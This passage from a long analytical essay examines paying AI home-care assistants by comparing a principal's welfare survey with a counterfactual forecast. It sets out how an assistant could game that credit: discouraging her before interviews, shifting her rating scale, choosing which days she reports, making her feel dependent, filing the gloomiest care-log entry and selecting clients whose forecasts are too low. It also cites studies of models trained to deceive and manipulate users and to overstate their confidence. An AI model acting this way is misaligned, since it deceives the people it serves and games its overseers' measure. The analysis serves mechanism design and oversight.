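If the same error enters both, (1 − *k*) of it remains in the credit, so the error cancels completely only when the forecast moves point for point with her answers. It will usually move less than that if the forecaster also uses her age, diagnosis and old records. In this table *k* is 0.5, the true effect is 6, and undistorted answers produce the correct forecast of 56.

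| What the assistant changes | Forecast | Survey score | Credited improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 | 62 | 6 |
| Her mood at the interview, 8 points lower | 52 | 62 | 10 |
| Her mood all month, 8 points lower | 52 | 54 | 2 |
| Her scale, so that she rates the same life 8 points higher | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| The same change of scale, but the forecaster reads only frozen inputs | 56 | 70 | 14 |
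| The days she reports to the forecaster, only bad ones | 50 | 62 | 12 |
| Her belief about coping alone, 12 points lower | 50 | 62 | 12 |

### Moods, scales, days and beliefs

The assistant can lower the level she reports by the way it talks to her before the interview. If it asks whether her back is worse again and mentions the shopping trip she had to cancel, she may describe herself as 8 points worse off than she otherwise would. The assistant then gains 4 points if she has cheered up by the survey, but loses 4 if she hasn't. Like the mills' tactic with their generators, this works only when the timing is right. An assistant that discouraged her before the interview and flattered her before the survey could gain from both errors. If each were 8 points, its credit would be 18.

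Her scale is the standard she uses to rate her life. If the assistant often talks about people her age who can't leave the house, she may rate the same month at 70 instead of 62. Unlike a passing mood, a new standard affects all her later answers, including those the forecaster uses, so half of the error cancels in the example. Freezing the forecaster's inputs makes the forecast action-independent but prevents this cancellation, so the survey adds the whole change of scale to the credited improvement.

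The assistant can also affect which days she reports. Suppose she has 20 good days a month, which she rates at 68, and 10 bad ones, which she rates at 50, for an average of 62. She rates a day in the forecaster's diary app when the assistant reminds her, and it reminds her only on bad days. Her diary then averages 50, although she rates each day honestly, and the forecast drops by 6. If the payer took the survey score from the same diary, that score would fall by 12 and the assistant would get no credit. The operator could prevent this by choosing days at random and contacting her itself. Even then, that morning's conversation with the assistant might affect which topics come to mind when she answers.

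Finally, the operator may ask how she thinks she would manage without the assistant. An honest and accurate answer would be 56. If the assistant keeps telling her how much it does for her, she may say 44, even though she has lost no skills and would still score 56 alone. The survey doesn't ask about this belief, so the forecast falls without a matching fall in her score. The assistant also has an incentive not to reassure her. If its praise convinced her that she would score 64 alone, the forecast would rise to 60 and the assistant's credit would fall to 2.

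### When treatment changes the standard

Quality-of-life researchers use the term "response shift" for a change in what a person's self-rating means. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds. In recalibration, a person's internal standard changes, so that she now rates as a 5 what she used to rate as a 7. In reprioritisation, some parts of life come to matter more to her and others less. In reconceptualisation, she changes her idea of what a good quality of life is. An illness or a treatment can cause any of these without anyone trying to influence her answers.

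In *Response shift masks the treatment impact on patient reported outcomes (PROs)* (2005), Ring, Höfer and colleagues measured this in 117 people in Dublin and Belfast who had lost all their teeth and received high-quality dentures. Each patient named the five areas of life that mattered most, rated each one, and divided 100 points among them by importance, which gave a score from 0 to 100. The average score was 75.0 before treatment and 73.2 three months later, a difference that could be due to chance.

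At three months, dental nurses also asked the patients to rate their earlier state again. The nurses told them to say how they now thought they had been doing, rather than try to remember how things had been. The new ratings averaged 69.2. Measured from that average, the patients had improved by a statistically significant 4.0 points.

A payer who used the first rating as the reference would therefore have scored the dentists at −1.8 points, and one who used the second would have scored them at +4.0. Ring and colleagues prefer the second figure because they think patients used one standard for both ratings at three months. But they acknowledge that if the original rating was valid, the treatment had no effect. Patients may have assumed that good dentures had helped, and lowered their rating of the past to match. The study didn't control for errors of memory, and this phase had no comparison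 group. At three months, 81% of patients named at least one new area of life, so the two original scores often didn't measure the same things.

The denture patients seem to have become stricter. But Korfage, de Koning and Essink-Bot (2007), in *Response shift due to diagnosis and primary treatment of localized prostate cancer*, found that men rated urinary, bowel and erectile problems as less bad once they had become patients who could expect to have them. A standard correction therefore won't work, because an intervention may make people either stricter or more lenient.

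Sawatzky and colleagues reviewed 150 studies. Some response shift was detected in 130 of them, but researchers found only 16% of the 4,868 individual effects they looked for. Where the size of recalibration could be calculated, most medians were between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations. If principals' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be 3 to 4.5 points, at least half of the assistant's true effect in the running example.

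Comparing the principal with people without an assistant wouldn't necessarily remove the error. *Implications of response shift for micro-, meso-, and macro-level healthcare decision-making* warns that two treatments may shift people's standards by different amounts or in different directions. A forecaster trained on people without assistants predicts how those people would rate a life, and the principal may no longer share their standards.

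### Can a payer correct for a changed scale?

Ring and colleagues used retrospective re-rating, which assumes that people think the same way when they rate the present and re-rate the past, and that they recall the right period accurately. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, tested both assumptions by asking 24 cancer patients to think aloud as they answered seven questions before and after radiotherapy.

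If the first assumption held, a patient's reasoning should have differed less between the present rating and the re-rating than between the two original ratings. It differed more for four of the five mental steps that the researchers tracked. Re-rating should hold constant the standard that patients compare themselves with, but that standard differed between the present rating and the re-rating in 83 cases, and between the two original ratings in 70. Patients referred to the same period and described it in a similar way in only 60 of 162 responses, which also counts against the second assumption. One man, asked to re-rate the week before his first interview, talked about the time before his cancer diagnosis instead.

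This was a small study, but *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* similarly concludes that memory errors are likely to affect re-ratings by older hospital patients. Re-rating can also make a programme look more effective, as in *Increased Effect Sizes in a Mindfulness- and Yoga-Based Intervention*. A larger effect may mean that re-rating has uncovered a real benefit, or that people who finish a course want to believe it worked.

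Using re-rating to reward an agent creates another problem. The principal re-rates how she was doing before the assistant arrived, but she does so after months of conversation with it, so the rating is not a frozen input. The assistant can lower the reference, without altering any old record, by persuading her that she was doing badly then.

Anchoring vignettes don't rely on memory. They are short descriptions of imaginary people, which respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults*, a 2026 study, used four vignettes describing fatigue, pain, enjoyment of life and the like at different levels of health. Suppose the principal rates one imaginary woman at 50 in January and 58 in June. The description hasn't changed, so the payer infers that the principal's scale has moved by 8 points and reduces the principal's own score from 70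 to 62.

The inference is sound only if she rates herself and the woman in the story by the same standard, and if the story means the same to her both times. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* compared vignette ratings with objective measures of mobility and cognition among people over 50 in eight countries. The method usually assumes that people rate themselves and the story by one standard, and that they all understand the story the same way. Both assumptions failed in comparisons between countries. Among people in the same country, the second assumption held in some countries but not in others. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, add that the assumptions often fail and that the questions take time and effort to answer.

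A payer would compare one woman with her earlier self, so differences between countries matter less. But an assistant could easily break the first assumption. If it praises how well *she* copes, she may rate herself higher and still give the imaginary woman 50, and the correction will miss the change.

Researchers who use vignettes can also mistake a change of mind for a change in how someone uses the rating scale. Korfage and colleagues used both re-rating and vignettes with 52 men, and interpreted the milder ratings as response shift. Some of the men may instead have come to believe that the side effects were easier to live with than they had thought.

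Calibration questions are less open to that ambiguity because they have the same objective answer for everyone. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues asked about 3,350 people such questions and found that they used response scales in substantially different ways. An assistant would have less reason to discuss the subject of such a question with its principal, but her answers may not reveal a change that affects only how she rates her own life.

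### What AI systems do to people's answers

An AI system trained on people's ratings can learn whatever behaviour raises those ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on approval or disapproval from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, and to claim that failed ticket bookings had gone through.

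When only 2% of the simulated users in therapy conversations rewarded harmful encouragement, the model also learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no deterioration. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data had mixed results. In the booking task, for example, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

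A payer who checked only averages would probably miss such targeting. If an assistant lowered the interview answers of 2% of its principals by 12 points, the average across all of them would fall by only 0.24 points.

The users in this experiment were themselves language models, and the training covered only one or two turns of conversation. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an assistant would learn to discourage someone at the start of a month to earn a reward at the end.

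In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to a group without one. After three weeks of conversations every other day, people with the flattering AI were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The time they spent with others didn't differ significantly.

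Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people's perceptions had changed rather than their behaviour. The flattering AI made people feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did, and a statistical analysis linked this narrower gap to the lower satisfaction. People may rate the same evening with a friend lower because their standard has risen. The difference is about 3 points when rescaled to a range of 0 to 100.

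If that drop were reflected in both the interview and the survey in the running example, the assistant would lose 1.5 points. A reward based on a wellbeing survey could thus discourage a kind of flattery that a reward based on immediate approval encourages. But if only the interview covered social life, the assistant would gain 1.5 points.

Principals may not object to flattery either. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Anderson and colleagues cite findings that people readily took personal advice from AI assistants but their wellbeing did not improve, and that flattering models made users more dependent and less willing to help others.

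### What she believes about coping alone

Very little research measures how an AI system changes people's beliefs about life without it. The closest result is from another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 592 people discussed a personal problem with an AI and then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had one conversation with a flattering version of the AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand than those who had talked to a neutral version. The effect was small (0.18 standard deviations). The experiment covered only one part of coping without the AI and didn't check whether the expected difficulty was real.

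Flattery may also push the belief the other way. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that an AI's praise can make people more confident in their abilities in the short term, while constant praise makes them overconfident and less able to correct themselves. The forecast could then be too high in the first months, and nobody could predict its later error without knowing how her confidence would change.

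An assistant that overstates its abilities can also influence whether the principal copes alone or relies on it. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study a user who can do a task herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay an AI agent to attempt it for a fee that burdens her less than the effort would. The agent knows its chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. It earns the fee whether or not it succeeds.

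Suppose the completed task is worth 10 to the principal, her own effort costs 6 and the agent's fee is 2. Doing the task herself leaves her with 4. Delegating leaves her with an average of 10 multiplied by the agent's chance of success, minus 2, so she should delegate only if that chance is above 60%. If the agent has a 30% chance but persuades her that it is 90%, she delegates expecting to gain 7 but gets 1 on average.

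Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting can't be an equilibrium in their two-round version of the game. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would blame a failure on bad luck. The agent would then exaggerate, because doing so wouldn't damage its reputation.

A language model then played the agent's role and was told its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, it had to judge its own chances. It was overconfident by 9.6 percentage points outside the game, and the game's incentives doubled that to 19.2.

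Arghal and colleagues estimated the user's loss by applying the AI model's measured habits to a mathematical model of a user and comparing an honest agent, the exaggerating agent and no agent. A user who believed the exaggerating agent's reports lost 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. She could not have recovered most of this loss by knowing the agent's habits, because 71% of it came from information that the reports no longer contained. When every agent was willing to exaggerate, she was worse off than with no agent unless at least 64% of agents were highly capable.

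The "user" was a formula, and the agent earned money for being chosen rather than for a credited improvement. The researchers had also specified exactly what the user would achieve alone, which made the comparison with no agent unusually easy. A real principal learns what she can achieve alone only by trying. If she delegates her prescriptions every month, she sees how well the assistant orders them but gets no new evidence of how well she would, so nothing in her daily life corrects what she tells the forecaster about coping alone.

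### Her authority over her own welfare

A payer could avoid these problems by excluding everything the principal says from the forecast, but that would discard evidence only she can supply. For example, she may know that her sister had planned to move in with her this autumn, which would have changed her life even without the assistant. Excluding her account also means that other people's records determine what counts as a normal life for her.

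The objection is stronger when a payer "corrects" her scale. An engineer can check a thermometer against a more accurate one, but *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* points out that self-reports have no external standard, only the respondent's own. Suppose the principal used to judge her months by how far she could walk, and now judges them by how often she sees her sister. The assistant may have talked her into lower expectations, or it may have helped her find what matters to her. A formula that converts her answers back to January's standard treats either change as an error.

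Yet accepting every answer the principal gives lets the assistant influence its own reward, and does little to protect her authority if her answers reflect what the assistant has told her. Anderson and colleagues argue that an AI system may challenge its user if it explains why and she can overrule it. That protects her choices, but she can't overrule an influence she doesn't notice.

Nobody knows better than the principal how her life feels now. But how it would have gone without the assistant is a question about cause and effect, and she can be wrong about that even if she is right about her own values. A payer could let her answers decide the survey score and give her opinion about coping alone little or no weight in the forecast. This would remove the problem in the last row of the table, but not the changes of scale, which do the most damage when the survey depends on her current answers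 and the forecast does not.

Interviewing the principal before the assistant arrives would preserve an account of her plans and priorities free of the assistant's influence. But the longer the payer relies on that interview, the more the payer holds her to priorities she may have given up.

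## When do errors shared between models help, and when do they hurt?

Errors shared by two models help a payer when the payment rule subtracts one model's error from the other's. They mislead a payer who takes the models' agreement as a sign that both are right. They also affect how much an agent can gain by looking for people whose forecasts are too low.

The usual measure of shared error is ρ, the correlation between two models' errors. It is 0 when one model's error doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 when the two errors rise and fall exactly together. The examples here compare ρ = 0 with ρ = 0.77, the average that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports among three language models forecasting public events.

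### Errors that cancel in the payment

Suppose the payer replaces the principal's survey with a language model that reads a transcript of a monthly conversation with her and scores her welfare. Write *m* for the error in that score and *f* for the error in the reference forecast. Then

credited improvement = true effect + m − f

If both models rate people who complain of pain 5 points too low, *m* and *f* are both −5 and the credit is exactly right. More generally, if the errors have standard deviations σm and σf, the variance of the payment error is

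σm² + σf² − 2ρσmσf

With both standard deviations at 10 points, the payment error has a spread of √200 = 14.1 points when ρ = 0, but only √46 = 6.8 points when ρ = 0.77. The smaller spread lets a payer tell sooner whether a credit of 6 points a month is real. If the errors are independent from month to month, the margin of error on the average (two standard errors) shrinks to 6 points after about 22 months at ρ = 0 and after about 5 months at ρ = 0.77. A model that misjudges the same woman in the same way every month would invalidate this calculation, because that part of the error never averages out.

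Shared errors cancel little, though, when the welfare score's error is much smaller than the forecast's. If the welfare score is accurate to within about 2 points and the forecast has a spread of 10, raising ρ from 0 to 0.77 only reduces the spread of the payment error from 10.2 to 8.6.

Shared errors also don't cancel when they are about life without an assistant. The score measures how the principal is doing with the assistant, so a model that underestimates how well widows cope alone may still score a widow correctly. The same belief makes the forecast of how she would do without the assistant too low, with no matching error in the score, so the payer overpays every assistant that serves a widow. Nobody appears to have measured the correlation between errors in welfare scores and welfare forecasts, so 0.77 is only an illustration here.

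### When the agent and the forecaster agree

A payer might check the forecast by asking the assistant's own model how the principal would have done alone. Assume that it answers sincerely, although it would earn more by giving a low number. If both estimates have an error spread of σ, the difference between them has a spread of

σ√(2(1 − ρ))

With σ = 10, that is 14.1 points at ρ = 0 and 6.8 at ρ = 0.77. At ρ = 0.77, the two estimates usually lie within 7 points of each other, although each is typically 10 points from the truth. The payer should therefore expect close agreement whether or not the models are right.

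Suppose both models predict 56, so their errors are the same. If the errors are normally distributed, the spread of that shared error is σ√((1 + ρ)/2). At ρ = 0 this is 7.1 points, so the second model reduces the uncertainty by almost a third. At ρ = 0.77 it is 9.4 points, only slightly below the 10 points for the forecast alone.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on a labelling task with about 1,000 items. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. In about half of the mistakes on those 51 items, the model chose the label "contradiction".

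### Choosing people whose forecasts are too low

When an agent can choose whom to serve, as the hospitals in Wang and colleagues' model could, how much it gains from choosing depends partly on the correlation between its errors and the forecaster's. Suppose an assistant company can take on one of ten people. It sees each person's reference forecast and uses its own model to estimate how that person would do alone. It then picks the person whose forecast is lowest relative to its own estimate.

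For each person, write *a* for the error in the company's estimate and *f* for the forecaster's error. The gap between the two estimates is *a* − *f*, because the true no-agent outcome drops out. The unearned pay is −*f*, so a forecast that is 8 points too low pays the company 8 points for nothing. Assume that both errors are normally distributed with mean zero and spread σ, and that the ten people's errors are independent of one another. The expected unearned pay follows in three steps:

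1. The gap has a spread of σ√(2(1 − ρ)), as before.
2. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen person's gap therefore averages 1.54σ√(2(1 − ρ)), or 21.8 points at ρ = 0.
3. On average, half of the gap is unearned pay. A large gap can arise because the forecast is too low or because the company's own estimate is too high, and when the two errors have equal spreads, each accounts for half.

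The result is

expected unearned pay = ½ × 1.54σ√(2(1 − ρ)) = 1.54σ√((1 − ρ)/2)

With σ = 10, this is 10.9 points at ρ = 0 and 5.2 at ρ = 0.77. At ρ = 0, a company that picked its client this way and did nothing for her would earn more on average than the home-care assistant earns for 6 points of real help. Correlation roughly halves the gain because a model that makes the same mistakes as the forecaster is less able to detect them. With a hundred people to choose from, the figures rise to 17.7 and 8.5. If the payer assigned people at random instead, the expected unearned pay would be zero, provided the forecasts are right on average.

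The protection depends on the company being about as inaccurate as the forecaster. If its errors have a different spread, σa, and the forecaster's have a spread of σf, the expected unearned pay is

1.54(σf² − ρσaσf) / √(σa² + σf² − 2ρσaσf)

| Spread of the company's errors (forecaster's is 10) | Unearned pay at ρ = 0 | Unearned pay at ρ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
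| 0 | 15.4 | does not apply |

When the company's errors are half as large as the forecaster's, correlation between their errors gives almost no protection. If both models' estimates for widows are too low, the forecaster's by 8 points and the company's by 4, the company's estimate still exceeds the forecast by 4 points, and the company can use that gap to identify people whose forecasts are too low. A company choosing among strangers may have no more information than the forecaster, but one deciding which of ten existing contracts to renew probably has much more, because it has had an assistant in each home for months.

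Training can also lead an assistant to favour people whose forecasts are too low, even if it never compares any estimates. Suppose the forecasts for widows are 5 points too low and the assistant's model makes exactly the same mistake. If the developer trains the assistant on the credited improvement, it would still receive 5 points more for serving widows than for giving other people the same help. If it had any say in whom it served, training would push it towards widows.

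### Predicting what the forecaster will output

The company in this example could see the forecasts before it chose. If it couldn't, it would have to predict them, which is different from sharing the forecaster's errors. A model can predict that the forecaster will output 50 without assessing whether 50 is right.

Suppose the company's predictions of the forecast have an independent error with a spread of 10 points, and the company picks the person with the largest gap between its estimate and the predicted forecast. Its expected unearned pay then falls from 10.9 to 8.9 points at ρ = 0, and from 5.2 to 2.9 points at ρ = 0.77. An agent built on the same base model as the forecaster might therefore share more of the forecaster's errors, which lowers the gain, but also predict the forecaster's output better, which raises the gain.

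Prediction is more valuable when the agent chooses words instead of people. Suppose the assistant drafts three truthful versions of a care-log entry and uses its own model to make a forecast from each. The forecasts are 56, 53 and 50, and it files the third version. If the forecaster responds the same way, the assistant gains 6 points over the first version without needing to know how the principal would have done alone. Shared errors help the assistant here because they make its own forecast from a text a good guide to the forecaster's.

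Researchers disagree about how much a common base model would help. *Looking Inward* (2024) compared models trained to predict their own behaviour with other models trained to predict the same behaviour. For example, both Llama 70B and GPT-4o were trained to predict Llama 70B. Every model predicted itself better than the other models predicted it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rival explanation, that models are better at predicting similar models and each model is most similar to itself. A payer would have more reason to worry if this explanation were right, because the advantage would then extend to an agent and a forecaster that are merely related.

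But a more recent test found no advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. After training, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. An agent from a different model family than the forecaster might therefore predict its output as well as an agent from the same family, if it had enough examples. None of these experiments involved forecasts of welfare. An assistant trained on the credited improvement gets information about those forecasts with every reward, whichever base model it uses.

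### How often models choose the same wrong answer

The broadest evidence on shared errors comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which studied more than 350 models. It compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, using only the questions that both models had answered wrongly. This prevents two good models from appearing alike just because both are usually right.

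| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On both leaderboards, pairs from the same company agreed more often, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy made a larger difference on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often. A payer who bought the best available agent and the best available forecaster might therefore get a pair with unusually similar errors, even if the two came from different companies.

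These percentages aren't values of ρ, so they can't go into the formulas. Kim and colleagues' third dataset is closer to the payment scheme, because 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings and correlated the differences. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. Some of that may come from quirks in the human ratings, which Kim and colleagues treat as the truth but acknowledge are subjective.

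In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question the comparison with random guessing. Some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer, and models may choose it for the same reason many people would. When Jo and colleagues allowed each answer to have its own difficulty, the excess correlation shrank sharply on both leaderboards and became slightly negative for some pairs.

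Their correction can hide shared errors, as their own results show. It estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model makes the same mistake, it classifies the question as hard and no longer counts the error as shared. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on Helm, those models looked independent. As they added other companies' models, correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. On Hugging Face, whose collection is more varied, some groups of related models remained after the correction.

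The reason models share an error doesn't affect the payment formulas, since a forecast that is 8 points too low costs the payer the same whatever the cause. The reason does matter if the payer hopes to reduce the correlation by switching to another developer's model, because a case that misleads almost every model will probably mislead the new one too.

### What the figure of 0.77 includes

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error on a question was its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs. Spiro contrasts these correlations with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research reports for human forecasters, and concludes that the models amount to a single oracle with some noise.

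But errors defined this way include the unpredictability of the events. Suppose two perfect forecasters both say 30% whenever the true chance is 30%. If the event happens, both have an error of −0.7, and if it doesn't, both have an error of +0.3. Their errors would correlate perfectly across any set of uncertain questions, although neither has made a mistake.

Spiro's own results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score, or average squared error, of 0.084 on the same questions. If the crowd's forecasts had been ideal, all of that would have been chance. After allowing for each model's average bias, the variance of the models' errors was about 0.162, and a correlation of 0.77 means that they shared about 0.125 of it. Removing the chance part from both figures gives

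(0.125 − 0.084) / (0.162 − 0.084) ≈ 0.53

Since the crowd wasn't ideal, chance accounts for less than 0.084, and the correlation between the models' own mistakes is between about 0.5 and 0.77. It could be below that range if the crowd had news that the models lacked, because events that looked predictable to the crowd may have been a matter of chance given only the models' information.

*TimeSeek* (2026) suggests that scoring forecasters against the same outcomes doesn't by itself make their errors similar. The size of a model's error correlated with the size of a prediction market's error at only 0.19 to 0.41. This comparison is loose because it ignores whether each forecast was too high or too low.

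Another complication is that the models may have seen some of the answers in training, because Spiro questioned them in 2025 about events going back to 2019. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested 15 models on prediction-market questions. The models with enough questions settled before their training data ended to allow a comparison were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on those questions than on later ones. When Spiro removed 154 questions that all three models had answered confidently and correctly, the average correlation stayed at 0.78, but this filter misses answers that leaked to only one or two of the models.

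Unforeseeable events cancel in the gap between the agent's estimate and the forecast, so they don't invalidate the calculation of unearned pay. If the principal unexpectedly breaks her hip, both estimates miss it equally. The payer only has to define the spread σ and the correlation ρ consistently, so that both include such events or both exclude them. If a spread of 10 points includes them, the matching correlation is 0.77 and the unearned pay is 5.2 points. If the 10 points cover only the models' own mistakes, the correlation is nearer 0.53 and the unearned pay rises to about 7.5 points.

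### Measurements without chance outcomes

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, avoided the problem by asking for quantities that are already fixed but that people can usually only estimate. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and measured each error in powers of ten.

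Between models, the average error on each question correlated at 0.83, but a few extremely large or small quantities inflated that figure. Methods less sensitive to extremes gave 0.64 to 0.67. Mistakes in the answer key would also look like shared errors, but an audit flagged only 5.5% of the questions, and removing them changed little.

For a payer who uses one forecast and an agent that makes one estimate, the correlation between single answers is more relevant. It was 0.59 for two different models and 0.91 for two answers from the same model. If welfare estimates were correlated to the same degree, with an error spread of 10, an agent choosing one person out of ten would gain about 7.0 points of unearned pay if it used a different model from the forecaster, and about 3.3 if it used the same one. But an agent using the same model could also rehearse the forecaster's reactions more easily,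 so the lower figure isn't a good reason to use one model for both jobs.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear sign that models from the same family had more similar errors than unrelated models, but Kim and colleagues found somewhat more agreement between models from the same company. Most of the 15 models were small, with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and estimating a known quantity is a different task from forecasting.

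Newer and larger models also tend to make similar forecasts. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared models' probabilities on 113 questions without using the outcomes. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, from three different companies, gave very similar forecasts. Grok 4 and a model trained specially for forecasting differed more from those three. An agent could therefore often predict one company's forecaster quite well by querying another company's model. This similarity doesn't prove that the models share errors, since accurate forecasters also agree.

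The estimation experiment also revealed an error that an agent could exploit without estimating anyone's outcome. All 15 models overestimated quantities below about two million and underestimated larger ones, though this pattern explained only about a sixth of the variation in a typical model's average error from question to question. If welfare forecasters pulled their predictions towards the middle in the same way, they might forecast 74 for someone who would score 80 alone. An assistant company could then gain 6 unearned points for each such client by preferring people who were already doing well, as New York's hospitals gained by operating on healthier patients.

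## What does tracing and restricting the forecaster's inputs achieve?

Tracing the forecaster's inputs lets a payer keep forged and agent-written material out of the reference forecast. Tracing alone isn't enough, because a genuine record from an independent source may still describe something the agent caused. If the payer allows only information fixed before the agent arrived, the agent can't affect the forecast at all. But this restriction makes the forecast less accurate, often much less, because earlier data predict individual lives poorly.

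### An input ledger

An input ledger has one row for every item the forecaster reads. For the home-care assistant, it might start like this:

| Item | Who recorded it, and when | Who could edit the record | Could the assistant change the fact? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital letter | Hospital, the month before the assistant arrived | Hospital staff | No | Frozen |
| Outdoor temperature | Weather service, daily | Weather service | No | Live, out of reach |
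| Average wage in the region | Statistics office, quarterly | Statistics office | No | Live, out of reach |
| Step count | Her watch, daily | Watch company | Yes, by taking her for walks | Live, reachable |
| Care log | Assistant, daily | Assistant | Yes | Live, reachable |

An item is frozen only if it existed before the assistant started and nobody has changed it since. A letter written in June about her health in January is live. The date printed on a document is weak evidence of when it appeared. Lu and Zhang built a news archive from pages collected in 2024 and 2025, but the articles' own dates ran from 1995 to 2029, so they went by when the web crawler collected each one. A payer can do something similar by copying the principal's whole file the day before the assistant starts and letting the forecaster read only the copy. The copy has to include the whole file because if the assistant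 later picks which ten of forty old letters to upload, the selection is live even though each letter is frozen.

Live inputs that the assistant can't affect help keep a forecast up to date. On the first day, the forecaster's operator could fix a rule such as "56, minus 1 point for each week of ice", then apply it as weather data arrives. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (2018) proves a matching result for training algorithms. A baseline can use the full sequence of outside inputs, including those that arrive after the action, without biasing what the agent learns, as long as the action doesn't affect them.

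Whether an AI agent can influence an input can depend on how widely its model is deployed. One assistant can't change regional wages, but a company whose model runs in a large share of the region's homes might.

### Separation inside a computer and outside it

Computer security has a strict standard for keeping one part of a system from affecting another, called noninterference. The assistant doesn't interfere with the forecaster if, with everything else held equal, the forecaster's output is the same whatever the assistant does. Write *e* for everything outside the assistant's control and F(a, e) for the forecast. Noninterference then requires

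F(a₁, e) = F(a₂, e)

for every pair of action sequences a₁ and a₂ and every *e*. Action-independence asks for less, because it requires the forecasts to be equal only on average.

Engineers can get close to this standard inside a computer. Programs affect each other through files, shared memory, network connections and a few subtler channels such as timing. Engineers can list these channels and block them, and for a small system they may be able to prove that none is left. If the forecaster runs on its own machine and reads only the sealed copy of the principal's file, the assistant has no channel through which to influence it.

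Nobody can draw up such a list for the principal's life. If the assistant's help changes what she buys, her bank statement changes too. Even if an engineer proved that the assistant never touched the bank's computers, the forecaster would still be reading a number that the assistant had changed.

### Verifying where an input came from

The simplest restriction is a list of approved sources. Lu and Zhang tested one against the fabricated news described earlier. They let the forecaster read only the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often in their archive, then added five false articles supporting a "yes" answer to each question.

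| Filter | Label on the false articles | Average change in probability | Eligible forecasts that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Various | +0.215 | 74% |
| Approved publishers only | Unknown publisher | −0.004 | 14% |
| Approved publishers only | Forged label of an approved publisher | +0.213 | 77% |

With the list, unknown sources had no effect beyond the roughly 12% of forecasts that flipped by chance. The list did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack. But the publisher's name was only a line of text that the attacker could write, and forging it restored the full effect.

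Lu and Zhang conclude that defences of this kind need signed feeds or verified web domains. To sign a feed digitally, a pharmacy's computer attaches a code to each record. Others can check the code but can't produce it without the pharmacy's secret key. The check has to happen before the text reaches the forecasting model, because the publisher's name didn't affect its forecasts.

Guessing an article's origin from its writing style is a poor substitute for tracing it. Text written by a language model tends to be unusually predictable to another language model, and a filter based on this caught every false article while wrongly removing 5% of genuine ones. But after the attacker changed one setting to make the wording more varied, 69% of the false articles got through and flipped 67% of the eligible forecasts.

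A list of approved sources also works less well for one person's records than for news. The care log may be the only daily account of how she is, and the forecaster loses it if the list leaves out the assistant. But if the assistant is included, a signature proves only that it wrote the gloomy entry, not that the entry is accurate.

### Who recorded a fact and what caused it

A signature on a pharmacy record proves that the pharmacy made the record and that nobody has altered it, but it can't show whether the principal would have collected the same pills without the assistant. The paper mills' meter readings had the same defect, even though they were true and came from the right meters.

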